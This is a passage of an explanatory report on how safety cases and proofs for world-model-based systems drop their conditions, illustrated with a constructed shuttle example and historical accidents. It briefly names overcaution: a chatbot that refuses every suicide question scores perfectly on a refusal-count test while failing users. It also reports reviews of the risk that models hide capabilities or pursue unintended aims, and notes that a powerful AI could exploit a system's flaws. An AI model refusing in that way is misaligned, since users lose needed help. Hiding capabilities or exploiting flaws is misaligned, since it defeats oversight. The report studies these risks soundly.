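Suppose two networks predict that the shuttle will stop in 13 and 17 metres. Their disagreement, measured as variance, is 4. If the shuttle stops in 15 metres, the average squared error is also 4. If the road is icy and the shuttle needs 27 metres, the average squared error is 148, but the disagreement is still 4. Disagreement is a proved lower limit on the average squared error, whatever the true distance, but it gives no upper limit. Networks trained on the same summer stops may make similar predictions for icy roads and all be wrong.

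Disagreement can still be a useful warning where the copies have little data and generalize differently. However, *Towards Safe World Models* notes that uncertainty estimates can get worse when conditions change, which is when developers most need them. The survey also notes that an evaluator that shares data or internal representations with the system it tests may fail along with it.

Using models from different teams helps only if their errors differ. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker asked when agreement among models gives a special reason to believe a prediction. It would do so, for example, if the set of models very probably included one that was right about the question. Parker concluded that the climate models of the time didn't meet the conditions for arguments of this kind, so their agreement alone couldn't show that a prediction was likely to be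 true. Scientists have other evidence for global warming, including basic physics, so her conclusion isn't an argument against it.

Agreement among the generated games is hard to interpret. Five language models wrote the games, and 99 of the 107 that didn't match the reference differed from it in the number of end states. If this was a mistake, a majority vote might well have kept it, because so many games shared it. But the references may instead have counted end states in an unusual way, and agreement among the language models can't settle which explanation is right. Where all five disagreed about a game, Djaffal and colleagues think the description probably allowed several reasonable models.

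### Expert judgement

An expert can notice what is missing from a model, which automatic checks rarely do. If a brake engineer points out that the shuttle's model ignores the slope of the road, anyone can confirm the omission and calculate its effect without relying on her reputation. Her approval of the model would depend on her reputation, because it is only as reliable as her ability to notice the faults that matter.

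In *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander reviewed evidence from several disciplines on how well experts judge safety risk. People become more confident in a safety analysis when it draws on more experts and combines their opinions with formal methods, and Rae and Alexander asked whether the analysis becomes correspondingly more accurate. They argued that experts' judgements plausibly deserve special weight, but only in fields where people understand the causes well.

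Feedback is probably part of the reason. A brake engineer who predicts a stopping distance finds out within seconds whether she was right, and can improve over hundreds of tests. If she estimates that the shuttle will overrun one crossing in 10,000, and it makes 20 crossings a day, she should expect to wait 500 days for the first overrun. Even then, she could learn little from a single overrun about whether the right figure was one in 10,000 or one in 3,000. Her judgement that friction and brake delay are the main causes of long stops therefore deserves more trust than her estimate of how often they will cause an accident.

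### Choosing a check for a use

Most of these checks are better at refuting a model than at supporting one, and what they refute depends on the intended use.

| Check | What a bad result rules out | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Realism score | Testing camera-based policies, if the images are incoherent | Very little without other tests |
| Following commands | Comparing the effects of different actions | Going on to compare the model with real physics |
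| Internal audit | Any use until somebody repairs the model | That the model describes some possible world |
| Correlation with real trials | Choosing policies by their simulated results | Choosing among policies like those tested |
| Agreement between models | Believing that all of them are accurate | A prediction, as far as the models' errors are independent |
| Expert review | Uses that depend on the cause the expert found missing | The model's account of causes, in a field experts understand well |

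A developer with ten versions of the shuttle's software could reasonably use a well-correlated model to choose two for road tests. If the model ranks them wrongly, the main harm is a wasted test. The town can't use the same correlation to decide whether the shuttle is safe enough to carry passengers, because that decision depends on how often the shuttle fails.

A world model can also help people find a policy's failures even if the model isn't accurate overall. The Gemini Robotics team edited pictures of a robot's workspace to include hazards, such as objects that are unsafe to grasp, and used a video model to simulate policies starting from those pictures. They then reproduced examples of the unsafe behaviour on a real robot. This confirms those failures, even if others in the simulation would not happen in reality. If the search finds no failures, the policy may be safe, or the model may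 be unable to generate the situations in which the policy fails.

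## How safety cases drop the conditions

The people who decide whether a town runs a shuttle service will read a safety case, probably without ever reading the proof or the test data. Some will read only its first page.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers now also write them for cars, hospitals and high-rise buildings. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the friction coefficient on the route is at least 0.4". Friction readings from a survey of the route are evidence for it. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the surveyors measured every crossing in both wet and dry weather. Several claims can support a larger one, up to a top claim about the whole system. Engineers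 often draw the result as a tree.

A condition can disappear at any step up the tree. In this constructed example, it takes three steps:

1. The theorem: in the model, a shuttle that brakes from 10 metres per second, 15 metres from the line, stops before the line for every friction coefficient of at least 0.4 and every brake delay of at most 0.2 seconds.
2. The engineers' summary: we have proved that the shuttle stops before the line under the assumed road conditions.
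3. The council's briefing: engineers have proved that the shuttle stops before the line.
4. The top claim: the shuttle is safe at pedestrian crossings.

The engineers replaced two numbers with a phrase, the council's officer cut the phrase because it sounded technical, and the author of the safety case assumed that a shuttle is safe if it stops before the line. None of them lied, but if the shuttle slid across the crossing every frosty morning, the top claim would be false even though the theorem would still be true.

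Something similar happened with the Boeing 787. In January 2013, a fire broke out in the auxiliary power unit of a parked 787, and nine days later the main battery of another failed in flight. In both cases, a short circuit in one lithium-ion cell made the neighbouring cells overheat. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes how the safety assessment came to exclude this possibility. In 2006, the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through a cell to cause a short circuit. From this single documented test, the company concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to others or start a fire. Thales, which designed the subsystem, relied on GS Yuasa's figures in its risk assessment. Boeing relied on Thales's assessment in its own, which the American aviation regulator reviewed.

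The final assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke below one in ten billion flight hours. At that rate, the chance of even one such failure in the first 52,000 flight hours was about 1 in 190,000, but both failures happened in that period. If Boeing had written the figure as "below one in ten billion, provided that a short circuit can't spread between cells", a reviewer might have asked whether one nail test was enough to support that condition. GS Yuasa also had more than 14,000 similar cells in service with no such failure. By the 3/n rule, that record supports an upper limit of about one failure per 4,700 cells, if each cell counts as an independent trial.

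### Six common misstatements

The table shows six ways to overstate a result, using constructed statements about the shuttle.

| Misstatement | Correct statement |
|---|---|
| The shuttle is safe at crossings. | According to the model, the shuttle stops before the line if friction and brake delay stay within the stated ranges. |
| Whatever the road looks like, the stopping distance has a 90% chance of falling within the margin. | The chance is at least 90% on average, over stops like those used for calibration. |
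| The model predicts 99.9% of trips correctly. | At each step, the model has at least a 99.9% chance of predicting the next position correctly. |
| The shuttle harms somebody on at most 1% of trips. | The difference between predicted and real camera images exceeds its limit on at most 1% of trips. |
| The shuttle is verified. | The software sends a braking command whenever the camera reports a person, if the computer runs the program correctly. |
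| The town's records give the true share of icy mornings. | The recorded share approaches the true one as the number of mornings grows without limit, if the climate stays the same. |

Feakins and colleagues found an unconditional claim in a published template for AI safety cases. The template is for an "inability" argument, which, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains, aims to show that an AI system lacks the ability to cause a certain harm. One of its claims is that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". The template links evidence directly to this claim, without an argument in between. But tests can show only that the system failed certain tasks when certain people tried to get it to succeed. An argument would have to explain why those failures rule out every novel attack, and it would need conditions, such as that the testers were as skilled as a real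 attacker.

Specialists can also confuse average coverage with coverage of each case. Ma and colleagues did so in the theorem for their simulated cart, but the mistake barely changed the final bound. It would matter much more to a pedestrian if their town applied the shuttle's 90% average to a frosty morning.

A guarantee for each step gives a weaker guarantee for the whole trip as the trip gets longer. In a hypothetical case, the shuttle's model predicts ten positions a second during a two-minute trip, or 1,200 positions. If each prediction has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chances add up to 120%, so the coverage at each step guarantees nothing about the whole trip.

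The same confusion between a score and harm occurs in safety testing of AI chatbots. The AI company Anthropic admitted this in a post on safety tests, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it wrote, "we mean that it scored better on a set of evals someone built". A chatbot that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, while failing a user who needed help. These scores involve no theorem, but proving a limit on the refusal rate wouldn't remove the problem, because the limit would still apply only to refusals. The equivalent for a world model is a limit on errors in image features, and those features may leave out the oil on a spatula.

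In the Deepwater Horizon disaster, careful work on one component did not protect the system. The drilling rig had a blowout preventer, a device meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency. According to Rae and Alexander, the preventer's control system alone had a 472-page risk assessment. In 2010 the preventer failed because the pipe had buckled and was hard to cut, which the assessment had not considered. Eleven people died. The assessment was not a formal proof, but a proof that the control system always sent the command to cut would also have left out the buckled pipe.

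The last row of the table is also a made-up example. Suppose the town has recorded 30 mornings, all mild, so the recorded share of icy mornings is zero. The law of large numbers implies that this share will eventually approach the true one. But after 30 mornings, the true share could easily be 10%, even if the mornings were independent, which consecutive October mornings aren't.

A guarantee can also exist in principle but be unavailable in practice. The title *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* is accurate, apart from a technical condition, but a developer who read only the title might not realize that the full calculation is usually infeasible.

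### Safety work that can't find a problem

A safety case can also leave out its conditions because the people who wrote it never looked for any. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft's manufacturers had completed a safety case for it the year before.

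*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, found that the people involved in the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had therefore started from the conclusion they were supposed to test. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

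Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, gave more detail in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The safety case had left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed XV230. Nobody at the base that flew and maintained the aircraft had helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. Haddon-Cave called such safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people who wrote them argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.

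The Nimrod's thirty years of flying are evidence, but mostly about younger aircraft. The air force had used its Nimrods more heavily since the late 1990s and kept postponing their retirement, which made maintenance harder. In this report's terms, this was a distribution shift. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which people had come to accept as normal.

Haddon-Cave also cited a list of common traps by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York. In one, the safety case claims that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to a hazard log, where the facts are less clear-cut. The word "identified" is also a major condition, because the claim does not cover hazards that nobody has thought of.

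The inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their authors would aim to manage risks rather than assume safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Haddon-Cave described safety cases as invaluable when people use them properly, and he didn't want to abolish them.

Rae and Alexander studied how safety work can produce this kind of false assurance. They use the term *probative blindness* for an activity that gives people more confidence than its ability to reveal problems justifies. For example, GS Yuasa scanned every finished 787 battery for stray debris and wrinkles in the cells, and rejected fewer than 1%. After the two battery failures, investigators found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show either defect. When they took apart batteries that had been in service, they found many defects.

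If a scanner passes defective batteries as often as sound ones, its results are no evidence about defects. But a 99% pass rate looks like evidence of good manufacturing to anyone who doesn't know this.

In other cases, the safety work did reveal a problem and people explained it away. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return in 2003, after foam from a fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. During the mission, a team of engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater. It predicted dangerous damage, but the engineers believed the model was overcautious and judged the damage acceptable. They were not very confident in this judgment, but less of their doubt came through as the result was passed to the mission's managers.

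The cautious world models that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend will often reject safe plans, and people who have seen many false alarms may start to overrule the models. A proof based on a model gives no protection once people overrule that model.

Before an earlier shuttle flight, analysts had put the probability that no foam would come off the same area at 99%. They had left out several known foam losses and counted flights with no records as flights with no loss. Investigators later estimated the probability of a loss at about 10%, ten times the 1% implied by the analysts' figure.

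Rae and Alexander examined only four accidents, and chose them because mistaken beliefs about safety had played a part, so their study can't show how common probative blindness is. They present its causes as hypotheses. One is that safety work often has two purposes, to find out whether a system is safe and to persuade others that it is. If a project's schedule leaves no time to deal with bad news, persuasion tends to take priority.

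### Claims about current AI systems

AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their most capable models. Feakins and colleagues object that most research on these safety cases focuses on the decision to release a model. The developer then argues that the model is safe because nobody found a problem in testing. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made while designing it, and tests are only one part of its safety case. Feakins and colleagues accept that the researchers test rigorously and aren't trying to produce paperwork for its own sake.

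The argument for a safety claim can matter as well as the conclusion, as a recent exchange shows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misalignment, roughly the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, on eight claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far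 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

One argument would stay valid longer than the other. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, the conclusion weakens with every more capable model, even if the safeguards stay just as good. A newspaper that reported only that METR agreed with Anthropic would leave out this condition. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, although it made no redactions.

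Claims about world models also reach the public without any safety case. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a world model for testing its driverless taxis. The model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generates camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser light). Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the car's own actions. Waymo showed simulated drives past a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur, and described the results as hyper-realistic.

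The announcement contains demonstrations but no error rates and no comparison between simulated and real outcomes. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also noted the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations. A product announcement need not be a safety case, and Waymo may have validated the model without publishing the results. But Waymo wrote that simulating rare events was "ensuring" that its driving system could handle them before meeting them on the road. The published videos show only that the model can generate convincing scenes of such events. They don't show whether a real elephant would move like the simulated one, or whether a taxi that handles the simulation would handle a real encounter.

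Waymo's low crash rate on real roads is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't establish how accurate the world model is in a tornado.

### Is "guaranteed safe" a misleading name?

Like the top claim about the shuttle, the name "guaranteed safe AI" leaves out that the guarantee is relative to a model. The researcher who compared the approach to layers of Swiss cheese thinks the name is wrong for this reason.

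One of the framework's authors had already written that the approach would not eliminate every risk from AI. The same author denies that developers must choose between complete certainty and mere estimates, because proofs come in different strengths. Another participant in the discussion distinguished the approach from the wider set of safety methods it belongs to. On this reading, the wider set is the "Swiss cheese" of overlapping, imperfect safeguards, and the approach can still offer real guarantees within it.

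The researcher who dislikes the name also gave what may be the best defence of the method. If engineers prove that each component works and that the components fit together, any remaining error must lie either between the model and the world or between the specification and what people want, so they know where to look. But Smith's false missile alarm and his faulty factoring program went wrong in these same two gaps.

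Another of the framework's authors argues that critics have the logic backwards: formal proof doesn't make safety easy, but a complex system without one is very likely to be unsafe, because a powerful AI system will find and exploit its flaws. If this is right, it is a strong reason to want proofs. But it also makes the framework's name harder to defend, because it only shows that proof is necessary for safety, and a system with a proof of one property can still be unsafe in other ways.

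Ordinary guarantees have conditions too. Few people think a washing machine's guarantee covers floods, and a buyer who is unsure can read the terms. Researchers who have read the framework's definition can understand "guaranteed" in the same way. The name is more likely to mislead in a headline or a council briefing, where the terms are missing. ARIA's programme, which grew out of the same ideas, avoids much of this problem because its name, "Safeguarded AI", describes a precaution without promising a result.

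## Stating the remaining assumptions so that they can be checked

A manufacturer prints the terms of a washing machine's guarantee next to the promise, so a buyer can read them. A safety case can likewise list a theorem's conditions next to the theorem, using a fixed form with an entry for every condition that a summary might omit. The table shows such a form for the shuttle's braking proof, filled in with invented evidence.

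| Entry | The shuttle's braking proof |
|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | Where the shuttle comes to rest after a braking command |
| Theorem | If the command comes 15 metres from the line, the shuttle stops before the line |
| Assumptions | Friction coefficient of at least 0.4; brake delay of at most 0.2 seconds; speed of at most 10 metres per second |
| Evidence for each | A survey of every crossing, wet and dry; 300 timed brake applications in the workshop; an electronic speed limiter |
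| Domain and time span | The six crossings on the route, from May to September, until somebody changes the tyres or brakes |
| Sign of a violation | A sensor reading below 0.4, or a full-braking stop that slows the shuttle by less than 3.9 metres per second every second |
| Response | The shuttle leaves service, and the duty engineer decides when it may return |

The claim names a specific quantity so that it doesn't rely on the word "safe". The theorem would still be true if a standing passenger fell over during an emergency stop, so the town needs a separate claim about passengers. The time span is included because evidence goes out of date, and a survey from May is of little use in January.

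The response should include the name of somebody who is responsible for it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which deals with AI agents that make commitments such as payments, also raises the issue of which assumptions the parties accept, who takes responsibility for them, and what happens if they fail. For example, a proof that a recorded payment stayed within budget doesn't show that the service charged no extra fees.

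### What supports each assumption

An assumption can have five kinds of support, and the last of them is none at all.

| Support | Example from the shuttle | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced by design | A limiter holds the speed to 10 metres per second | The limiter breaks |
| Tested beforehand | Mechanics time the brakes in the workshop | The brakes wear |
| Monitored in use | Sensors measure friction along the route | The alarm comes too late |
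| Supported by judgement | An engineer thinks nobody will overload the shuttle | The engineer is wrong |
| Unsupported | Nobody has asked whether the council will resurface the road | Anything |

Some of the assumptions behind earlier guarantees are much easier to support than others, and the braking range is one of the easiest. Engineers can measure friction before the service starts and keep measuring it afterwards, and a single reading outside the range shows that the assumption is false. If the shuttle also stays in its depot whenever sensors read below 0.4, the town has enforced the assumption. The town then has to trust the sensors instead of the weather, but it can test the sensors in a workshop.

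Exchangeability is harder to check. Developers can enforce it within a set of recorded trips by choosing the calibration trips at random, but they can't include future trips in that selection. For those they can only monitor it, and the monitors in the section on changed policies typically needed more than a hundred cases to detect a change.

The Bayesian guardrail assumes that the true theory is in its collection. Nobody can enforce this without already knowing the truth. Monitoring gives some protection, because if every theory predicts badly, the true one is probably missing. But a collection can fit all the observations so far and still be wrong about an action nobody has tried, which is when people most need the guardrail. The assumption therefore depends on somebody's judgement, and it is unsupported unless somebody has argued for it.

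### Marking the weak points of an argument

A safety case often mixes reasons why the system is safe with reasons for trusting the evidence. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues separate these into two arguments. They mark an *assurance claim point* wherever the safety argument depends on the reader accepting that some claims are enough to support a larger one, that background information such as a list of hazards is right, or that a piece of evidence supports a claim. For each point, the second argument gives the reasons to accept it, what remains unknown, and why that is tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues call any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence an *assurance deficit*.

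Their example is a hypothetical insulin pump. The argument for its safety relies on a design document, which would be wrong about a pump that the patient had altered. They accept this deficit because nobody has reported such tampering and because the pump's own checks would probably detect it. Patients who alter their pumps may not tell anyone, so the lack of reports is weak evidence and most of the support comes from the pump's checks.

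Suppose the shuttle's surveyors never measured friction in the rain. Hawkins and colleagues give four ways to reduce such a deficit. The town could change the design by fitting tyres with better grip, or limit the service to dry days. It could also find independent evidence, such as stopping tests in the rain, or improve the existing evidence by repeating the survey in wet weather. If all of these cost too much, the town has to judge how likely it is that the friction claim is false and how much of the argument depends on it.

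The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), which defines a common notation for drawing safety cases, added claim points in its third version. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* proposes similar marks that link the design-time argument to a separate argument about the system in operation.

### Counting the doubts that remain

*Eliminative argumentation* starts from defeaters, the reasons for doubt that Assurance 2.0 also requires people to look for. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) argues that confidence in a claim should grow only as people identify defeaters and rule them out. It distinguishes three kinds of defeater, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The conclusion is false if Tweety is a penguin, and the evidence is false if Tweety is a bat. If Tweety is a chick of a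 species that flies, the evidence is true but doesn't justify the conclusion.

In a more realistic example, Goodenough and colleagues consider a claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. A design review found no ambiguity, and logs showed no errors by users. They identify six specific doubts about this evidence and rule out four, including the possibility that the reviewers looked at an out-of-date design. Two doubts remain: the test users may not have been typical, and the conditions of use may not have been either. They write the result as 4|6, read as "4 out of 6", and don't treat it as a probability.

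The two remaining doubts are more informative than the score. Anyone could raise the score to 44|46 by adding and answering forty trivial doubts, but the test users might still be untypical. Goodenough and colleagues also say they are mainly interested in the doubts that remain.

The method works for proofs too. Goodenough and Weinstock (2015), in *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, list three doubts about any proof that uses a model: the proof may contain a bug, the model may not fit the system, or the theorem may not express the property people care about. Their example is a triangle with sides of 3 and 4 that meet at a right angle, for which Pythagoras's theorem proves that the third side is 5. For a physical triangle, they suppose that the two sides are each measured to within 0.02 and the angle to within 1 degree, each with 99% confidence. The third side is then within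 0.05 of 5 with 99% confidence, but they had set out to show that it was within 0.02. An error of 1 degree in the angle changes the third side by about 0.04, more than the errors in the two sides combined. Measuring the angle more precisely would therefore help more than measuring the sides more precisely, and improving the proof wouldn't help.

### Contracts between components

When different teams build parts of a system, one team may assume something that another team has to provide. An *assume-guarantee contract* records both sides of this. As *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines it, a contract is a pair (A, G), and a component fulfils it if A implies G: whenever its inputs satisfy the assumptions A, its outputs satisfy the guarantees G. The shuttle might have these two:

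- **Camera.** It assumes daylight and a clean lens. It guarantees to report anyone on the crossing before the shuttle is 15 metres from the line.
- **Brakes.** They assume a friction coefficient of at least 0.4 and a report before the shuttle is 15 metres from the line. They guarantee that the shuttle stops before the line.

The camera's guarantee covers the report that the brakes rely on, so the combined contract doesn't have to list that report as an assumption. The remaining assumptions are about the surroundings, namely daylight, a clean lens and enough friction. If the timetable runs until ten at night, anyone who compares it with the combined contract can see that it conflicts with the daylight assumption, even though each team has done its job correctly.

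Engineers can also work backwards from the property they want. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) splits a property P of the whole system so that one component has to satisfy "A implies P" and the other has to satisfy the assumption A. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) shows how to calculate the weakest A that a controller needs from the neural network that interprets its surroundings. For the shuttle's brakes, A would be that the network makes a report when the shuttle is about 14.7 metres from the line. Proving that a network satisfies A is hard, so engineers can instead monitor its outputs during use.

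Real cameras occasionally miss people. *ScenicProver* (2025) therefore defines the probability that a system satisfies a contract, and *CUBICS* (2026) gives a separate degree of belief in the guarantee for each situation. The degree of belief for the shuttle's camera could then be higher on clear mornings than in rain at dusk.

Contracts also reduce the work of replacing a component. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), engineers should have to re-establish only the contracts and evidence that the change affects. The braking proof would still hold if a new camera met the same contract as the old one. A new planner would affect much more, because it changes the situations that all the other components must handle.

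### Do these methods help people find flaws?

No published controlled experiment appears to compare reviewers who use these methods with reviewers who don't. The evidence comes from case studies and practitioners' own accounts.

The most detailed case study is of the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider by removing the particle beam before it can cause damage. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) used public documents to write an eliminative argument for this system and identified 105 doubts. CERN's experts confirmed that ten of these were both relevant and not covered in detail in the documents. The researchers calculated that they had found 102 of 108 relevant doubts, or 94%.

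These results are encouraging, but they come from a single system, and the study didn't compare the method with any other. Several of its authors work for the company that makes the software they used. The ten doubts were missing from public documents, but CERN's engineers may still have considered them. The 108 relevant doubts include only those that the researchers or the experts thought of, so the 94% doesn't account for any that everybody missed.

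*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, recruited from the researchers' own contacts. Twelve had used defeaters. One said the method had revealed about 25 problems that the organisation's earlier safety cases had missed, about 12 of them hard to fix. Practitioners also complained that it was unclear when to stop looking for more doubts.

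AI systems can also suggest doubts. In a study by Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), developers of two industrial safety cases confirmed 25% of 171 AI-generated defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, reports a trial in which eight practitioners added about 32% of the suggestions to their safety cases. The practitioners and the language model each found some doubts that the other missed. A bad suggested doubt mostly wastes a reviewer's time, whereas supporting evidence invented by a language model could make an unsafe system look safe.

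### Keeping the record up to date

A form can become inaccurate within months, so somebody has to keep it current. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard card for each doubt. It records which claim the doubt affects, what would trigger it, where it applies, how people will monitor or reduce it, and what risk remains. In one example, a drone's sensors may disagree in glare, causing it to miss another aircraft. The proposed remedy is to limit how far the camera can turn towards the sun, but according to the card, this isn't available on every airframe. Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested the cards in user studies.

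Two proposals from 2026 deal specifically with world models. In *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a post from the University of York, Zou (2026) points out that assumptions, operating limits and bounds on uncertainty often lie outside the world model itself. The simulator, the runtime monitor and the safety case may then each define the system's operating limits differently. Zou wants world models to represent these assumptions, limits and bounds explicitly, along with causes and effects.

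The causal part matters because a correlation can mislead a planner. Suppose the shuttle's model learned from human drivers, who slow down in fog and rarely crash in it. The model might associate fog with safety, although fog is dangerous for a shuttle that keeps its speed. Zou names an approach, Structural Causal World Models, and leaves describing it to a later post.

Stanford Law School's proposal calls for a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, what it inferred about its surroundings and what it did. The record should also identify the versions of the model and simulator, the decisions of any safety layer, and any human interventions. Deployers should be able to state where the model stops being reliable, whether anyone has independently tested how well its results transfer to the real world, who approved the evidence, and who can stop the deployment.

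After an accident, such a record could help investigators work out which assumption failed. If the shuttle hit somebody on a dry road, they could check whether the camera had detected a person and whether the planner was the approved version. But the record contains only what the shuttle perceived. If the camera missed the pedestrian, the record shows an empty crossing, and the investigators would need a witness or footage from another camera. Both proposals are outlines, and neither post reports a trial.

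### Rewriting "verified safe with 99.9% confidence"

Suppose a supplier tells the town that the shuttle's new planner "is verified safe with 99.9% confidence". When the town's engineer asks what the 99.9% measures, the supplier explains that the planner uses a learned world model, whose margin of error the developers calibrated on 999 summer trips, each past one crossing. On at least 99.9% of such trips, on average, the shuttle's real path stays within the margin. A verifier then proved that a shuttle within the margin never enters the crossing while somebody is on it, as long as the camera reports everyone in time and nobody steps out faster than 3 metres per second.

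The engineer now claims that, if five assumptions hold, the shuttle has at most a 0.1% chance on each trip of entering the crossing while somebody is on it. The town wants to run the service all year, so the engineer estimates how often each assumption would fail over a year of trips.

| Assumption | Support | Basis for the figure | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trip is exchangeable with the summer trips | None in frost | Frost on about 15 days a year | 4.0% |
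| Nobody steps out faster than 3 metres per second | Tested beforehand | 8 cases in 2,000 filmed approaches | 0.4% |
| The camera reports everyone in time | Tested beforehand | No misses in 1,000 staged approaches, so about 3/1,000 | 0.3% |
| The shuttle runs the verified planner | Enforced by a check at start-up | The engineer's judgement | 0.1% |
| The verifier has no bug that affects the proof | Supported by judgement | The engineer's judgement | 0.1% |

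The doubts add up to 4.9%. By the inequality from the opening section, the chance of entering an occupied crossing is at most 0.1% + 4.9% = 5%. This lowers the supplier's 99.9% to 95%, and frost accounts for four fifths of the 5%.

A tenfold better guarantee from the supplier would need at least 9,999 calibration trips and would reduce the total only to 4.91%. Friction sensors that kept the shuttle in its depot on nine out of ten frosty days would reduce the total to about 1.4%, of which frost and people who run would contribute 0.4% each. The engineer might next ask for a proof that allows people to move at 5 metres per second, although the shuttle would then have to slow down more often.

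The rewritten version also makes clear that the 99.9% applies to each trip. The shuttle makes 20 trips a day, or 7,300 a year, so even if every assumption held, the guarantee would allow it to leave its margin on about seven trips a year. The council might not have guessed this from the original wording.

The true risk is probably much lower than 5%, because the sum counts every frosty trip as a failure even if the crossing is empty. If somebody is on the crossing on only one trip in 20, the frost figure can be divided by 20 only if people are no more likely to cross on frosty mornings than at other times. That is doubtful for a crossing outside a school in January.

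### Incomplete lists, unread lists and invented numbers

A theorem's list of assumptions is complete in one respect, because a correct proof uses no others, but nobody can list every cause that might make an assumption false. Engineers can reduce this problem by stating assumptions in terms of measurable quantities. For example, if the town's form requires a certain minimum deceleration, a monitor can detect the slower braking caused by a trailer even if nobody had thought of trailers.

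This doesn't help with harms outside the quantity that the theorem bounds, or when the alarm comes too late. The engineer should therefore add a line to the table for everything else, with a figure above zero, perhaps based on how often earlier lists were incomplete. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise further doubts, but reply that every project stops looking at some point, and that writing the doubts down lets others judge whether it stopped too early. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a stricter rule, under which the top claim counts as unsupported until somebody has dismissed every known defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

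A long list may also go unread. The argument for the CERN system has 506 parts, and few council members would read that many. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that full documentation takes a lot of time. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors include minor doubts and leave out serious ones to make a safety case look robust. A long list makes this easier to hide. Hawkins (2025) argues in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that improving how people develop safety cases will help more than new notations, since the main weaknesses include confirmation bias and treating the safety case as paperwork.

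The best remedy is to put the largest doubts in the claim itself and leave the rest for specialists. In the planner's case, this adds one clause for the council to read, "except in frost, which nobody has tested". The town can also enforce some assumptions automatically. A sensor that keeps the shuttle in the depot during frost works whether or not anyone has read the safety case.

The objection about invented numbers has the most evidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument. They found examples of implausible results for nine of them, and knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed in 2024, 13 viewed such methods negatively, and only two had used one on a real system. Some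 thought that a number with no basis in reality was worse than having no number.

However, leaving the doubts out amounts to setting them all to zero, as the supplier did by quoting only 99.9%. The engineer can also vary the guesses to check how much depends on them. If the frost figure were half as large and all the other doubts were twice as large, frost would contribute 2% and the next largest doubt 0.8%, so the town should still deal with frost first. The figures are good enough for that decision, but not for certifying that the shuttle enters an occupied crossing on at most 5% of trips, because a slightly higher guess for any one of the doubts would raise the total above 5%.
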